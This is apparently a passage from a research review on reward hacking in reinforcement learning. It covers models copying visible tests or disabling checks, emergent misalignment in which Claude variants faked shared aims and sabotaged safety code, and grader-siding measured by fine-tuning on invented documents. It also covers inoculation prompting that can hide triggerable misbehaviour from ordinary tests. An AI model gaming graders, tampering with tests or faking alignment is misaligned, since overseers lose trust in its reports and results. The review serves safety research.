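Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning, so most of its increase came from reinforcement learning. The models also cheated in a new way on HumanEval, by copying answers from the visible tests, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had disabled the test on the number puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward.

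The percentages warrant some caution because they cover only programs that passed the visible tests. If training made a model worse at honest programming, exploits would make up a larger share of those programs even if the model cheated no more often. The judge's labels also showed only moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

Penalizing tampering during training reduced the transfer. Each time Qwen2.5-7B tampered with a file on the number puzzle, the trainer subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 from its reward. With larger penalties, the share of exploits on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. The trainer doesn't need the right answer to detect tampering, because it can compare the files before and after the attempt. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed the exploits, but the stricter prompt reduced correct solutions to zero and the milder one left them at about 40%.

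Another possible remedy is to reward models for resembling good demonstrations as well as for passing the test. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on the same puzzle with a reward learned from demonstrations, 10% of which were exploits. These models cheated very little and solved almost as many puzzles as models rewarded for true correctness, whereas models trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to cheat. The method depends on most of the demonstrations being legitimate solutions.

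### From cheating on tests to unrelated harm

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more broadly. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the study used versions of Anthropic's Claude that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In unrelated settings, these models later pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code used for safety work.

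*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks. These models too became misaligned in other ways, so the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. But the researchers deliberately filled most of the dataset with exploits, so the result doesn't show that a few accidental ones would have the same effect. Exploits made up only 1.2% of Khalifa and colleagues' data, but they tested for cheating on other programming tasks and left open whether it also leads to deliberate deception.

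### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

One explanation for the wider harm is that the model learns to aim for a high score from the grader instead of doing the task. This is hard to observe because both goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if each copy follows the preference that its documents attribute to the grader. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might otherwise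 assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

One test compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
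|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also taught four versions of o3 that different authorities had conflicting preferences about neutral matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, their choices changed much less.

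This doesn't show that flawed verifiers caused the change, since tracking the grader can increase a model's reward even when the grader's verdicts are right. The comparison also covers only one training run, and the trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The researchers don't know why. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. But it counts against assuming that every RLVR run produces a reward-seeker.

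More direct evidence about flawed verifiers comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with editable tests. Both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that exploit. However, the researchers compared each model with its untrained version, not with a copy trained on the same tasks with protected tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the increase.

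### When many tasks share the same flaw

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to identify the training pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

*Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, each response either involves thinking about the reward or relies on task-specific habits. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. As environments are added, training in each one reinforces an approach that carries over well.

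A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose training in one environment strengthens a strategy by $g$ there and by $\tau g$ in each of the others. If a developer divides the same amount of training among $N$ environments, a trick that works in only one gets a boost of $g/N$ there. A strategy that works in $k$ of them gets, in each of those,

$$\frac{g}{N}\big(1 + (k-1)\tau\big)$$

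With 100 environments and a $\tau$ of 0.1, a strategy that works in all of them gets 10.9 times the boost of a trick that works in one, and a strategy that works in 20 gets 2.9 times the boost of that trick.

This suggests that a verifier flaw shared by many environments does more harm than a different flaw in each. Synthetic tasks are especially prone to shared flaws, because one pipeline can copy a faulty test template into thousands of them. The exploit then becomes a strategy that works across environments, even without any reasoning about how the work is graded. This may have happened with the Qwen Team's models, which learned to look up published fixes for many different bugs.

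When verifiers have many different flaws, no single exploit works on all of them, but working out what each one checks would. Varied flaws should therefore favour reward-seeking, whereas a shared flaw should spread one particular exploit. Fixing the most common flaw may not remove the pressure towards reward-seeking if many others remain. No experiment has yet compared shared and varied flaws with the same number of errors.

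The toy model leaves out some effects that could reverse its prediction. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, one reader objected that thinking about the reward adds overhead, so a model shouldn't learn to do it if it still needs the specific skill for every task. Another suggested that habits tied to a particular context might be easier to learn. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that transfer from different environments is additive.

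### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the verifier. During training, the prompt permits or requests the shortcut, and the developer removes that text when people use the model. Højmark and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap between what the developer intends and what the verifier rewards. A model that takes the shortcut is then following its instructions, so training no longer rewards it for disobeying them.

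The prompt may also reduce how much the model has to change, because a model that already takes the shortcut when prompted has little left to learn from further training on it. The evidence partly supports this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly different prompts brought out a bad behaviour before training, and how well each prevented the model from learning it. The correlation between the two measures was 0.57 for reward hacking and ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in three other settings. Some prompts that strongly brought out the behaviour still gave poor protection.

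In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, telling the model during training to exploit the test, a technique called inoculation, nearly eliminated exploits once the instruction was removed. It also slowed learning of the real task, and the share of correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data produced fewer exploits and more correct solutions than inoculation did. Højmark and colleagues cite a study of inoculation by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that it can partly reduce emergent misalignment.

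Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can make a large difference to how well it works. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented it, but prompts that only mentioned being "evil" worked less well. A prompt can also fail because the model doesn't follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many inoculation prompts didn't bring out the bad behaviour they described, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

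The main objection to inoculation is that it can hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models whose training data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. Models trained with one inoculation prompt never did so when the prompt was absent, but did so in 90% of responses when it was present. Close paraphrases of the prompt also triggered the behaviour. With a different inoculation prompt, the models gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation, but some harmless-looking prompts raised the rate again.

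*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that marks the training setting with an invented word. The table shows how misaligned the model was when ordinary words in the prompt hinted at such a setting.

| Hint in the prompt | Tests similar to training | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
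| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Even a prompt that negated the original instruction often brought the behaviour back. This matters for coding agents, which often work in a sandbox and may receive prompts much like those used in training. A safety test that uses an ordinary prompt could miss this behaviour.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back. It uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and pairs clean examples with other prompts, including some that negate the inoculation prompt. The model can then learn to produce the behaviour only when given the exact instruction. But the developer has to know which examples are bad, and could often remove them instead. Developers can't do either if they don't know the verifier's flaw.

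### Honest mistakes and knowing exploitation

A false positive can reward a model that made an ordinary mistake or one that knew it was cheating. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points, for example, hacked its reward without knowing that a reward existed. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might behave as intended only because it expects the grader to notice cheating, and would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

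Many of the wrong answers that verifiers accept in ordinary datasets look like unintentional mistakes. The weak Python tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* rewarded bugs that the models were already writing, and there was no sign that the models learned to look for gaps in the tests. But some models in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles disguised a list of labels as a rule, which is harder to explain as an accident. Both count as false positives, so an error rate can't show which behaviour a verifier is reinforcing.

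Inoculation gives the best evidence that the difference matters, because the same kind of response can affect later behaviour differently depending on whether the training prompt asked for it. What a model learns from an exploit therefore depends on the reward and partly on what the exploit means in context. If the model treats a wrong answer as an honest attempt, rewarding it may teach the error without teaching deception.

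That conclusion is indirect, because these experiments changed the prompt and not whether the model knew its answer was wrong. A direct test would reward the same number of false positives in two groups of models, one that made mistakes and one that recognised the verifier's flaw and exploited it. It would then compare the groups' behaviour on unrelated tasks. The training tasks and final answers would have to match as closely as possible between the groups. None of the studies above made this comparison.

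The two kinds of response would also be difficult to sort, because a model's written reasoning may not mention the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of thinking about grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
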